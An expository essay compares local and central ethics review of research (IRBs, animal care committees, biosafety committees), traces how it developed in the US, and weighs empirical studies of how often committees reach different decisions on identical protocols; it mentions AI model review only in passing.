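# Local or Central Review: Consistency, Expertise and Local Knowledge in the Oversight of Research and AI

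## What research review committees do and where they sit

Researchers who want to experiment on people, on animals or with hazardous organisms usually need a committee's approval before they start. The committee reads the protocol, a written plan that describes what the researchers will do, to whom or what, what could go wrong and how they intend to limit the harm. It then approves the plan, asks for changes or rejects it. Most of these committees belong to the university or hospital that will do the research.

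For decades, a trial of a new drug at twenty US hospitals usually needed approval from twenty committees, even though every hospital followed the same protocol. Each hospital's committee had to approve the protocol before that hospital could enrol anyone. If nineteen approved it and the twentieth wanted a different consent form, the research team either used a different form at that hospital or went back to the other nineteen committees. If the twentieth refused, the trial ran without that hospital's patients. Hahn, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*, note that as multisite trials became more common, it was unclear whether a full review at every site protected participants any better. US rules now call for a single committee to review most federally funded multisite studies.

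A review is local when the reviewing body belongs to the institution or company doing the work, and central when one body serves many institutions or companies.

### The three committees

The committee in the drug trial is an institutional review board (IRB), the US name for what most other countries call a research ethics committee. Its duties come from the Common Rule, the regulation that US federal agencies share for the research on people that they conduct or fund. *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), requires an IRB to have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no tie to the institution, whether direct or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may give the board information about it but takes no other part in the review. The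 board can also invite specialists, who advise without a vote. A full meeting needs a majority of the members, including a nonscientist, but it can go ahead without the unaffiliated member, which weakens that member's position.

To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have kept the risks as low as sound design allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It also checks that the choice of participants is fair, that people will give informed consent and, where it matters, that the researchers will monitor safety data and protect privacy. Its remit excludes the possible long-range effects of applying the results, such as effects on public policy.

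An IRB may approve a protocol, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. If it disapproves, it must give written reasons and let the investigator respond. For low-risk studies and minor changes, the chair or an experienced member can approve alone, but only the full board can disapprove. Once a study is running, the board can suspend or terminate approval if the researchers depart from the board's conditions or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Hospital management can block a study that the IRB has approved, but cannot authorise one without the IRB's approval.

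Research on animals goes to an institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC). Two sets of federal rules govern its membership, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025) sets them out in a guideline for the committees at its own laboratories. The committee must have at least five members, with no more than three from the same administrative unit. They include a veterinarian responsible for the animal programme, a scientist experienced in animal research and a person from outside the institution. An older NIH guideline also lists a member whose main concerns are not scientific. Like an IRB, the committee can approve a protocol, ask for changes or withhold approval. NIH's *A tutorial for new animal care and use committee members* also covers the suspension of animal work.

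An IACUC must also review the institution's whole programme of animal care and inspect all of its animal facilities at least once every six months, a duty that Roger Williams University's *Semiannual Program & Facility Review Checklist* takes from Public Health Service policy. A distant committee can read a protocol as well as a local one, but inspections are hard to move elsewhere because somebody has to walk through the animal rooms.

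The third committee is the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews laboratory work with material that could infect staff or escape. Its current federal remit is research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA that researchers have joined together or made) at institutions that NIH supports. University of Kansas Medical Center's *Committee Membership* quotes the current NIH rule, which requires at least five members who together can judge the technology and its risks to public health and the environment. Two must be outsiders who represent the surrounding community, compared with one outsider on an IRB, probably because a laboratory's neighbours, unlike people in a drug trial, have not signed a consent form.

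An IBC's characteristic decision is which containment level an experiment needs, on a scale of laboratory precautions from 1 to 4. Under the current rules, which NIH (2026) compares with a draft replacement, a local committee needs NIH approval before it lowers the containment level for any project. The draft would require that approval mainly for first requests involving the two most dangerous classes of organism and leave the rest to local committees. It would also let a single IBC member approve several kinds of lower-risk work on behalf of the whole committee.

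The same draft, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would widen the IBC's remit from engineered genetic material to biohazards generally, including natural pathogens and toxins. In it, NIH calls the three committees the "foundational pillars" of institutional oversight. NIH is taking comments until October 19, 2026. As of a June presentation, NIH (2026) planned to publish the final policy in the autumn.

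### Why the United States put review inside institutions

Committee review of federal research on people began at a single hospital. Since 1953, researchers at the NIH Clinical Center have needed a committee's approval before experimenting on people, according to *Report on Charge III*. Katz, Brown and colleagues wrote the report for the panel that the government convened over the Tuskegee study, in which Public Health Service doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated. But most of the growth in research was at universities and hospitals that NIH funded but did not run. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, a history of the federal rules, puts the NIH grant programme at $4 million in 1947 and more than $100 million ten years later.

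In February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, made prior review a condition of Public Health Service grants for clinical research, and by July he had extended it to all of the Service's grants and awards involving human subjects (Stewart, 1966, *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation*). Applicants had to explain how their institution would submit the investigator's judgment to "a committee of his institutional associates". Members could not have a vested interest in the project, and the institution could bring in outside consultants.

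Stewart held each institution that received a grant responsible for the safety of participants, which seems to be why it also set up its own review committee. A clarification issued that December added that each project raises its own ethical issues, and that a competent group at the institution could decide which ones mattered by looking closely at the study. The institution also had to ensure that the work complied with the laws of the community where it took place. These arrangements suit a study run by one investigator at one hospital, as most then were, but the directives contain no procedure for a study that several institutions run together.

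Congress put the arrangement into law with the National Research Act of 1974. The Act required every body that applied for a grant or contract for research on people to give assurances that it had established an "Institutional Review Board" (IRB) to review the research it conducted or sponsored. *Protection of Human Subjects* (1975), the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare regulation that carried out the Act, quotes this passage. Hahn and colleagues describe how thousands of local IRBs developed under this requirement.

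The 1975 regulation allowed a lead institution and its partners to agree on one board with representatives from each, if the department approved. The regulation gives a medical school and its affiliated hospitals as an example of where such a board might be permanent. This text does not support the statement in Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?*, an essay defending local variation, that federal regulations required an IRB review at each site until NIH changed its policy. The twenty reviews in the drug trial seem to have been at least partly the institutions' choice. Hahn and colleagues found that local IRBs still varied in their willingness to defer to a shared board after the Food and Drug Administration had encouraged central review in 2006.

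Before the Act passed, Katz and colleagues proposed a National Human Investigation Board above the local committees. They considered local review an important advance, but they objected that the government's standards were vague, that no one published the committees' decisions, and that committees often neglected to check on studies after approving them. The board would write detailed policy, publish important decisions and set up appeals for investigators who disagreed with their committee. Local committees would still review each protocol, so the proposal centralised setting the standard but not applying it, two jobs that people often confuse. Congress did not create the board.

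### From the hospital's own committee to a national board

Review committees can be ordered roughly by their distance from the research site. The closest is an institution's own committee, most of whose members work there. An institution can instead sign a reliance agreement, a contract by which it accepts another institution's IRB as the reviewer of its research. A university in another state may then decide what happens to its patients in a study. Further away is the commercial board, usually called an independent IRB, a company that reviews protocols for a fee and belongs to none of the hospitals in the trial. The most distant is a national board, which a government runs or authorises to review for institutions across the country. The same choice now arises for AI models, which can be reviewed by the company that trains them, by a government institute that tests several companies' models,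 or by outside assessors who work inside the company.

Under the Common Rule, each institution in a joint study remains responsible for safeguarding the participants, even when an outside IRB does the review. The institution and the outside IRB must record in writing which of them does what. Someone at the institution still has to know what the board decided and make sure that the staff follow it.

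The scale also does not determine who sits on the committee. NIH (2011) allows an outside organisation to run an institution's IBC if the institution registers the committee itself and at least two unaffiliated members can represent the surrounding community. The organisation administering the review can therefore be in a different city from the members who represent the community. "Local" and "central" are better read as descriptions of who runs the review than as guarantees of what the reviewers know.

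### Four grounds of comparison

People who argue about where review should sit appeal to four different things, often without separating them.

Consistency is the degree to which a set of committees reaches the same decision on the same protocol. Researchers can measure it by giving several committees an identical protocol and comparing the decisions.

Expertise is the reviewers' knowledge of the science, ethics and law relevant to a protocol. A committee can draw on its own members for this knowledge or bring in consultants.

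Local knowledge means knowing the local context, that is, the facts about a site's participants, staff, institution and law that could change a reviewer's decision. In the drug trial, a reviewer with local knowledge might know that one hospital has no spare intensive-care beds at weekends, or that many of its patients do not read English.

Independence means that reviewers are free from the influence of people who gain if the study goes ahead. Salaries, fees and friendships can reduce it, as can those people's power to choose a different reviewer next time.

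Moving review between local and central committees can improve one of consistency, expertise and local knowledge while damaging another. The conflict is clearest between consistency and local knowledge. The Harvard Medical School essay describes a hypothetical study that could leave participants unable to exercise strenuously. A committee at a hospital that mainly serves active-duty soldiers may rate that harm very differently from one at a hospital that mainly serves the elderly, and both may be right about their own patients. A single board that gave one rating for both hospitals would be consistent, but probably wrong about one group of patients. It could avoid the mistake by asking each hospital about its patients, but it would then depend on the local knowledge it was supposed to do without.

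Consistent decisions can still be wrong. If a single board reviews a study for twenty hospitals and underrates a risk, patients at all twenty are exposed to it. Twenty separate boards will decide less consistently, but one of them may notice the problem and tell the others.

Choosing reviewers for their expertise can make a committee less independent, because in a small specialty the people who best understand a protocol tend to be the investigator's colleagues, collaborators or competitors. Stewart's formula, a committee of associates with no vested interest in the specific project, excludes anyone with a stake in that study but still allows members who work near the investigator or share an employer that wants the grant. Including an unaffiliated member only partly solves this, since that person may have just one of five votes.

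A board outside the hospital is not necessarily independent either. A commercial board has no colleagues to please at any of the twenty sites, but it still has to please its customers. Katz and colleagues saw a similar problem at the national level. They wanted their proposed board to sit outside the health department because they did not believe that an agency that conducted a great deal of research, and funded much of the rest, could oversee it dispassionately.

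## How often committees disagree about the same protocol

When two committees review the same protocol, one may approve it while the other refuses it. Both may also approve it but put it in different risk categories, ask for different wording in the consent form, or take very different lengths of time to decide. Researchers often report all of these differences as "inconsistency", although a refusal keeps a study out of a hospital and a change of wording may take the research team an hour.

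The evidence also comes from studies with very different designs. In some, researchers gave several committees an identical protocol as a test, so any difference in the answers came from the committees. In others, a team running a real study at many sites recorded what each site's committee required. These decisions had consequences, but each committee saw a local version of the application from a local investigator, so it is harder to tell differences in judgment from differences in circumstances. A few researchers asked committee chairs how they would classify a procedure.

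### Flawed protocols sent to 22 boards

In an early test, *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982), Goldman and Katz sent three protocols to 32 IRBs at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 took part. Each protocol raised serious ethical issues and had a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. The boards fairly consistently objected to the consent forms, but they did not identify the same deficiencies.

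Accounts of the boards' verdicts in Goldman and Katz's study conflict. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. But Goldman and Katz write in their abstract that the boards largely agreed in withholding approval and differed in their reasons. The finding about reasons holds on either account, but the study is poor evidence of how often verdicts differ.

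The chair of one participating board later challenged the paper, arguing among other things that scientific design was not an IRB's business. If only some boards took that view, boards that read the protocols equally well could still have reported different faults, because they disagreed about what they should check. The present Common Rule leans towards Goldman and Katz's view, since it requires boards to consider whether the risks are as low as sound design allows. Ten of the 32 boards also never took part, and nobody knows how they would have decided.

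### Agreement beyond chance

Goldman and Katz studied only three protocols, so they could not say much about how well boards agree in general. To measure that, researchers need many protocols that two committees have each judged, and must allow for the agreement expected by chance.

The usual tool for this is kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers after the agreement expected by chance is removed. It is 0 when the reviewers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The formula is

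kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two committees each read the same 100 protocols, and each approves 80 of them. If their decisions were unrelated, both would approve about 64 protocols (80% of 80%) and both would refuse about 4 (20% of 20%), so they would agree on about 68 by chance. If they actually agree on 70, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.70 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. The second committee refuses 5 of the 20 protocols that the first refuses, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

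The same 70% agreement would mean much more if each committee approved only half of the protocols it reviewed, because chance agreement would then be 50% and kappa would be 0.40. A percentage of agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the approval rate, and approval rates in ethics review are high. The National Academies describe a teaching hospital whose IRB, in one year, disapproved none of 168 new protocols and deferred about 8%.

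High approval rates also make kappa harder to interpret. If two committees each refuse 2 protocols in 100, but not the same 2, they agree on 96% of the protocols, yet their kappa is slightly below zero. Most researchers would be happy with that level of agreement. The low kappa does reflect a real lack of association, since a refusal by one committee doesn't make a refusal by the other more likely, but with so few refusals a single case can change kappa substantially.

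### 150 animal protocols judged twice

The largest test of this type concerned animal research. In *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (2001), Plous and Herzog collected 150 protocols that IACUCs at US universities and colleges had recently reviewed, and had a second IACUC judge each one. The first and second committees' decisions were statistically unrelated, even for research that involved pain or the animal's death.

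Plous and Herzog's study is the strongest evidence, among the studies of disagreement, against the idea that a committee's verdict reflects the protocol it reviews. Because they used 150 protocols, they could test whether committees agree on which proposals are better. A study of a single protocol can't test this, however many committees read it.

Several features of the study would have lowered the measured agreement. The second committee knew that its decision was part of a study and would not affect any animals. It was reading a protocol written for another institution's facilities and forms, without the investigator to explain it. The protocols were real proposals from working scientists, and most were probably acceptable. When proposals differ little in quality, even good judges will seem to rank them almost at random. Still, it is hard to believe that these features would have reduced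 the agreement to nothing if the committees shared a firm standard.

Committees may not share a standard for judging protocols. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, a survey of the literature, describes a small 2002 study of US committee members' attitudes to judging scientific merit and alternatives to animal use. The members were unsure what they were supposed to assess. Interviews with members of Swedish committees suggested that personal views of ethics, hierarchies among the members and each committee's own traditions influenced decisions.

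### A trial that twelve English committees thought was real

In most tests, as in Plous and Herzog's, the committee knows it is taking part in an exercise. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, avoided this problem with the help of the Health Research Authority, which runs England's research ethics committees. They submitted the same application to 12 committees through the normal online system. The committees had agreed to take part in an exercise of this kind, but their members did not know which application was the test. Four of the committees' coordinators noticed the duplicates, and the Authority asked them to keep quiet.

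The application described a real trial the team was planning with about 4,500 premature babies. Some hospitals stop milk feeds during these babies' blood transfusions and others continue them, and nobody knows which practice better prevents a serious gut disease. The team wanted to assign each baby at random to one of the two practices. Staff would explain the trial to the parents and enrol the baby unless they objected (opt-out consent).

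Nine committees approved the trial and three refused it, all three because of the opt-out consent. One of the three said that it did not recognise opt-out consent as a concept and called it "recruitment without consent". Of the nine that approved the trial, four raised no concern about the opt-out, according to the paper's table of responses, and five first asked for better records, a form or card for parents, or further justification. One of those five initially wrote that the opt-out did not seem ethical, but changed its mind when the team sent more evidence.

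Two of these 12 committees picked at random would have a 41% chance of having reached opposite verdicts. That is high for committees that belong to one national service, follow the same procedures and were reading the same text. The disagreement also matters to the choice between local and central review. A UK study at many hospitals needs approval from only one ethics committee, so its investigators never find out what the others would have decided. Gale and colleagues point out that this arrangement largely hides inconsistency. The verdict may still depend on which committee receives the study.

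The 41% is probably higher than a typical application would produce. The team put four unusual features into the application to see how committees would react, and decided beforehand not to give up any of them. Normally, a committee that dislikes opt-out consent asks for an ordinary consent form, the researchers supply one, and the study goes ahead. Two of the three committees that refused had asked for an ordinary consent form, and they refused because the team declined to supply one.

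The sample was also small and partly self-selected. The Authority invited 88 committees, but only 27 agreed, and the other 61 gave no explanation. The team then chose from the 27, mainly on whether the committees had different coordinators and whether a researcher could get to the meeting. Committees that volunteer for a consistency test may be more confident in their work than those that decline, and the real spread would then be wider than the study found.

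Committees sometimes wanted opposite things. One asked the team to rewrite the two-page information sheet for parents to cover everything in the official guidance, while another found the sheet complex and rather long. Ten of the 12 committees objected to a sentence implying that babies might be safer inside the trial than outside it, although most then accepted a milder version. The team also had to argue more with some committees than with others, writing 164 words in reply to one and 5,227 to another.

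### The Shared Ethical Debate exercises

The Authority also runs its own tests, called Shared Ethical Debates, a few times a year. In each one, it sends a previously reviewed application to around twenty committees and compares the minutes of their meetings. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two of these exercises at the Authority's request and then applied the same method to the minutes from the neonatal trial.

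In the nineteenth exercise, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, which means the researchers must settle some points before approval, and six gave an unfavourable one. In the twentieth exercise, 20 committees considered a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies who share a bed with a parent. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one. Some committees thought including vulnerable young mothers was a problem, while others thought it was necessary to the research.

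Trace and Kolstoe were more interested in what the committees had talked about. They read the minutes, sorted every comment into themes and counted how many committees had raised each theme. The 15 sets of minutes on herbal medicine contained 315 comments, which they sorted into 130 themes. Fourteen committees queried or commented on the trial's overall objectives and outcomes. But 106 of the 130 themes each came up in a third of the committees or fewer.

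To turn this into a score, they called a theme a "top theme" if more than half of the committees had raised it, though their lists also include a few themes that exactly half had raised. A committee's score is the share of the themes it raised that were top themes. A committee that raised 10 themes, including 6 top themes, scores 0.60, and one that raised 35, including 5 top themes, scores 0.14.

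Those were the highest and lowest scores among the committees in the three exercises. The averages were 0.23 for herbal medicine, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for the neonatal trial, so between two thirds and three quarters of the points a typical committee raised were ones that most of the others had not. Trace and Kolstoe found that the herbal medicine score was significantly lower than the other two. They attribute this to the contentious subject and advise comparing committees within an exercise rather than across exercises.

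The score helps identify a committee that spends its meeting on matters no other committee cares about, but it is easy to overinterpret. A committee that finds a real danger the others missed lowers its score by mentioning it. The score also depends on how finely the analysts divide the comments, since splitting one common theme into five rare ones makes every committee look less consistent.

More seriously, Trace and Kolstoe did not separate favourable comments from critical ones. All 12 committees that reviewed the neonatal trial mentioned opt-out consent, so it became the most widely shared theme of the exercise and raised every committee's score, even though it was the one issue on which their verdicts differed. Two committees could discuss identical themes, score 1.0 each and reach opposite decisions.

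The exercises had weaknesses that the neonatal test avoided. The committees knew that the application was not live, and some seem to have overcompensated by raising a great many points, while others raised strangely few. The committees also could not speak to the researchers. Trace and Kolstoe think some decisions would have been different if they had, which seems likely given how often committees changed their position during the neonatal test. Trace and Kolstoe also found no clear reason in the minutes why similar discussions led to a provisional opinion at one committee and a refusal at another.

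### Real studies at many sites

When researchers had to get approval from every hospital's board, some of them recorded what each board decided. These decisions had consequences, and the boards did not know that anyone would compare their decisions.

Silverman, Hull and Sugarman (2001), in *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions within the context of a multicenter trial*, looked at 16 hospitals in a US trial of treatment for acute lung failure. One board waived informed consent, five allowed relatives to consent by telephone, and three allowed the hospital to enrol prisoners. The approved consent forms ranged in difficulty from about eighth-grade level to university level. Because the boards' consent rules differed, a patient whose family could not reach the hospital might enter the trial at one site and not at another. The study could reveal little about refusals, because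 hospitals could take part in the trial only if their boards approved it.

Stair, Reed and colleagues (2001), in *Variation in institutional review board responses to a standard protocol for a multicenter clinical trial*, studied how 44 boards reviewed the same emergency-department trial. The boards asked for an average of 3.5 changes per site. Ninety-one percent wanted changes to the consent form, and somewhat under half wanted changes to the research process or to logistics and supervision. Boards approved eight applications with little or no change. All 44 eventually approved the same basic protocol, with the same entry criteria, treatment and data collection. Local investigators took a median of 58 days to submit their applications, and approval took a median of 38 days from submission.

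McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues (2003) found wider differences over risk in *Problematic Variation in Local Institutional Review of a Multicenter Genetic Epidemiology Study*. Thirty-one boards reviewed the same cystic fibrosis study and rated its risk from minimal to high. Seven boards used expedited review, the quicker route for low-risk research, and 24 took it to a full meeting. Some required one consent form and others as many as four. Local facts can hardly explain the whole range, since families gave much the same samples and information everywhere. But boards may have disagreed about how much harm genetic information could do if it leaked.

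The most detailed record is from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former US military personnel. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) tracks one observational study through review at 43 VA primary care clinics. Nobody in the study received an experimental treatment, and the team had designed it to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 required a full committee meeting, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky. Since all 43 clinics belonged to the VA, differences between employers are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

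The team spent about 4,680 staff hours on the approvals over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per clinic. Approval took between 52 and 798 days. About three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% asked for any change to the procedures or substance of the research. Most of the other changes they asked for were to the wording of the consent document. Green and colleagues also say that 12 sites asked for provisions that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and that two insisted on them.

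Smaller studies fit the same pattern. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* reports that a team at nine sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages of material without any substantial change to the study's essential procedures. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed a quality improvement study through 14 IRBs. Twelve used expedited review and two held a full meeting, and 11 of the 14 sites had to document participants' consent. Approval took 14 days on average, while local investigators took 45 days to submit the application. Some of the delay that researchers blame on boards therefore happens before submission.

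Even when a board approves a study, the changes it requests can matter. Dziak, Anderson and colleagues (2005), in *Variations among Institutional Review Board Reviews*, examined a telephone survey of 3,000 patients at 15 primary care sites, including the effect of different procedures for notifying patients. How researchers first approach people can affect who takes part. Gale and colleagues presented a similar argument to the English committees, citing evidence that asking people to opt in produces a healthier sample than letting them opt out. If half the sites use one method and half the other, the research team may compare groups that differ for reasons unrelated to its research question.

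All of these records come from applicants, most of whom were annoyed by the process. The applicants decided which requests were pointless and which raised the risk to participants, and a board member might describe some of those requests differently. The studies also lean heavily towards low-risk observational research, where a full board meeting looks most wasteful and boards had the least chance of catching something dangerous.

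Differences in review speed are particularly weak evidence of differences in judgment. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* covers 15 committees at several universities, each with its own caseload. Three had a median review time of 57 days, compared with 28.5 for the other 12, and the gaps were large even between committees at the same university. Committees that met less often took longer. Local patients, state law and ethics cannot explain why two committees at the same university differ so much, and much of the difference seems to be administrative.

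Now that most federally funded multisite studies go to a single IRB, US researchers have fewer chances to repeat this kind of comparison.

### Asking chairs to rate the risk

A board's view of risk can determine what a study needs for approval, especially if it involves children. Under US rules, a board can approve a paediatric procedure with the usual permissions if it carries no more than minimal risk. If the risk is slightly higher and the child does not stand to benefit, the study must be likely to produce important knowledge about the child's own condition. Any other study with no prospect of benefit to the child needs special approval from the federal government.

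For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned 188 randomly selected IRB chairs and asked them to sort common procedures into these categories. A single blood draw was the only procedure that a majority called minimal risk, and 19% did not. For allergy skin testing, 23% of chairs said minimal risk, 43% said a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27% said more than a minor increase. At those rates, two chairs picked at random would classify allergy skin testing differently about two times in three.

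The chairs' answers are the clearest evidence that boards differ in judgment and not just in style, because the chairs all answered the same question without any local paperwork. The categories also have legal consequences, so a study that used skin tests on healthy children might be approved easily at one hospital and need federal permission at another.

But Shah and colleagues surveyed individual chairs by telephone rather than full committees. In a real review, the members would know the child's age and health, who would do the test and what the researchers would do if something went wrong. They would also discuss the protocol, which might bring boards closer together than their chairs' first reactions, or might equally push them further apart if the chair tends to win the argument. The survey could not show which, so it is best taken as a measure of how vague the categories are.

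### Verdicts and requested edits

The studies that recorded committees' decisions found very different levels of disagreement. The last column of the table gives the chance that two committees picked at random from the same study made different decisions. This chance depends only on how the decisions were split.

| Study | Committees or sites | Decisions | Chance that two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
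| Herbal medicine exercise (Trace and Kolstoe) | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51% |
| Neonatal trial (Gale and colleagues) | 12 | 9 approved, 3 refused | 41% |
| Sleep box exercise (Trace and Kolstoe) | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 39% |
| VA observational study (Green and colleagues) | 43 | 42 allowed, 1 refused | 5% |
| Emergency-department trial (Stair and colleagues) | 44 | 44 approved | 0% |

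The three tests are at the top and the two real multisite studies at the bottom. One reason is that the tests deliberately used awkward applications, or at least ones likely to cause argument. Another is that researchers in the real studies wanted approval and would usually change whatever a board disliked, so an objection that might have led to refusal led to a revision instead. Such changes were impossible in the two Shared Ethical Debate exercises, and the neonatal trial team declined to make them on the main point.

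So neither the 41% nor the near-unanimity at the bottom of the table reliably measures how often committees disagree about ordinary research. The near-unanimity shows that boards eventually approved the same studies, sometimes after researchers had made different concessions to different boards. If one board approves a trial with telephone consent and another approves it without, both decisions count as approvals, even though some patients can join at only one of the two hospitals.

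Trace and Kolstoe report a similar pattern in earlier research, with committees fairly consistent in their final opinions but often inconsistent in their reasons. Most of the recorded variation is in the edits committees request, and they request more edits to consent forms than to anything else. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, Lidz and colleagues studied 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at 10 large medical institutions and found that the panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of them. In half of the reviews, the panels did not compare risks and benefits, one of the main judgments the Common Rule requires. Members may have made that judgment individually before the meeting, but this still seems a strange way to use the meeting time.

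The National Academies summarise a 1970s survey of 61 institutions in which IRBs often modified consent forms, but the modified forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals. Of the IRBs surveyed, 14% modified every study they reviewed, while 22% modified no more than a third. The boards reviewed different protocols, which may explain some of the gap.

These studies mostly cannot show whether differences between the sites justify any of this variation. The English tests come closest to ruling out local circumstances, since every committee read the same application, and the VA study comes fairly close. In the trial of lung failure treatment, state law or hospital practice could partly explain why committees differed over who may consent and how.

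### Disagreement and protection

Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, reviewed 43 studies of US boards. Many documented variation in how boards worked and what they decided. The studies provide considerable detail on how long approval takes and how often boards rewrite consent forms. None measured whether review protects participants, so it remains unclear from these studies whether participants come to less harm at a hospital with a strict board than at one with a lenient board.

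*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, a later and wider search, had a similar result. It covers 198 papers on research ethics review. About three quarters dealt with administrative processes and about half with the views of committee members, but only seven were about research participants. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2023 that the two federal agencies that oversee IRBs check whether boards follow the regulations but have not assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people. GAO attributed this partly to the lack of validated measures.

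It is hard to measure how much harm a board prevents. Researchers would need a comparison group in studies that nobody had reviewed, and *Institutional Review Board Assessment* notes that creating one would be very difficult or impossible. Removing a single board would not help much either, because investigators design their studies knowing that some board will read them, and there is no record of the dangerous studies they never propose.

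Goldman and Katz's method partly solves this problem. When the organisers of a test know what is wrong with a protocol, they can count how many of the faults each committee finds, which measures accuracy as well as agreement. The method works best for faults that everyone would recognise once someone pointed them out, such as a missing warning in a consent form or a dose above the safe limit. For a question like opt-out consent in a trial of two standard treatments, the organisers would first have to decide which of the 12 English committees had been right.

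## Whether disagreement between committees is a fault

People who complain that committees disagree usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Committees should treat like cases alike.
2. Two applications to run an identical protocol are like cases.
3. So when one committee approves the protocol and another refuses it, at least one of them is wrong.

Disagreement between two boards shows that one of them is mistaken only if every protocol has exactly one right verdict. Suppose a protocol is so finely balanced that the rules permit a board either to approve or to refuse it. If one hospital's board approves it and a second hospital's board refuses it, patients at the second hospital have some reason to complain, but neither board has made a mistake. Similarly, if a lecturer passes one of two equally good borderline essays and fails the other, either mark is defensible, but the student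 who failed still has a grievance.

So inconsistency can be a sign of error, or unfair in itself, or both. A single board would remove the unfairness even if it was no wiser than the boards it replaced, but it would reduce error only if it was wiser. Spellecy and May (2012), who have both served on IRBs, also worry that variation undermines the legitimacy of review. A researcher who thinks a refusal was bad luck may be more tempted to look for another board, or to leave something out of the next application.

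### Whether boards owe each other consistency

Hardly anyone rejects the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Ho (2016) argues in *Keeping it Ethically Real* that people who agree to settle moral differences by giving reasons commit themselves to arguments by parity. If they treat two cases differently, they have to point to a relevant difference. Ho was writing about clinical ethicists, who advise hospitals on hard treatment decisions, but IRBs are in much the same position because they must give written reasons when they disapprove a study.

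*Are the criteria for approval sufficient to protect research participants* (2022) reaches the same principle from quality control, arguing that a good process gives nearly the same output whenever it gets the same input. A decision should therefore not depend on who sits on the board, which meeting takes the protocol or where the protocol falls on the agenda. This is hard to dispute for the agenda, because no board could cite a protocol's place on it as a reason for a decision. The argument is weaker for membership, since US rules call for members of varied backgrounds, presumably because different people notice different things. There would be little point in specifying the membership if it should never affect the result.

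It is less obvious that the principle binds separate boards. Nobody thinks it unfair that two states have different speed limits. Robertson, in *Variability in Local IRB Regulation*, considers whether universities are like small states with their own values. When he moved to the University of Arizona, he learned that telling participants how much he would pay them, as he had done for years, was supposedly "undue influence". Defenders of federalism call the states laboratories of democracy. But boards mostly deliberate in private, and Robertson points out that a laboratory is useful only if others can see what it does and judge whether it works.

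He also compares boards to prosecutors, who have wide discretion in applying a law they did not write. This seems the better comparison, since the boards all apply the same Common Rule. Robertson found one policy question on which some universities forbade what others required, although almost nobody in the ethics literature argued for either extreme. Such differences look more like accidents of local policy than considered disagreement.

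### Differences between sites

The second premise, that identical protocols are like cases, is easier to attack. A protocol may carry more risk at one hospital than at another, and a board has to judge the study as its own hospital will run it. In *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, Rosenfeld calls variability a sign of good decision-making when it rests on a factual difference and the board explains it well. He objects only to arbitrary variability. This is a fair reply to the argument, but it requires the board to name the difference and show why it matters.

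Boards often cite the values of their community instead. For *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 institutions for about two hours each. All of them favoured local review, and several claimed that only a local board could reflect community values. But none gave a clear example of two communities whose values differed. A chair in a rural area came closest, saying that people there were harder to recruit than in the city where he had trained. He attributed this to unfamiliarity with research and the three-hour drive that some patients would face.

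The interviews suggested that boards differed because of the chair's character, the most vocal members and the institution's history. Some had become more cautious after federal audits or research shutdowns, or because they feared them. One chair argued that a board in another state could not judge risks to local patients as well as his own could. He also said that in a consortium where he did research, the boards argued about wording but hardly differed on risk.

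Klitzman's finding is only suggestive. He set out to study research integrity, and central review came up along the way, so the lack of a good example may partly reflect what he asked. His interviewees also had better examples of local facts, such as which patients a hospital serves, than of local values. Still, if community values caused much of the variation, 46 people keen to defend local review should have been able to give an example.

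Universities with several boards can test whether local conditions explain disagreement, because their boards share a city, a state's laws and usually a set of hospitals. At Ohio State, according to Relias Media's *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions*, a policy committee discusses widespread inconsistencies between the university's boards. If one board approves a study without questions and another asks for many changes, the staff want to know whether the first is approving research that is too risky. This seems the right way to use disagreement, as a reason to look more closely at the decisions without assuming which board is wrong.

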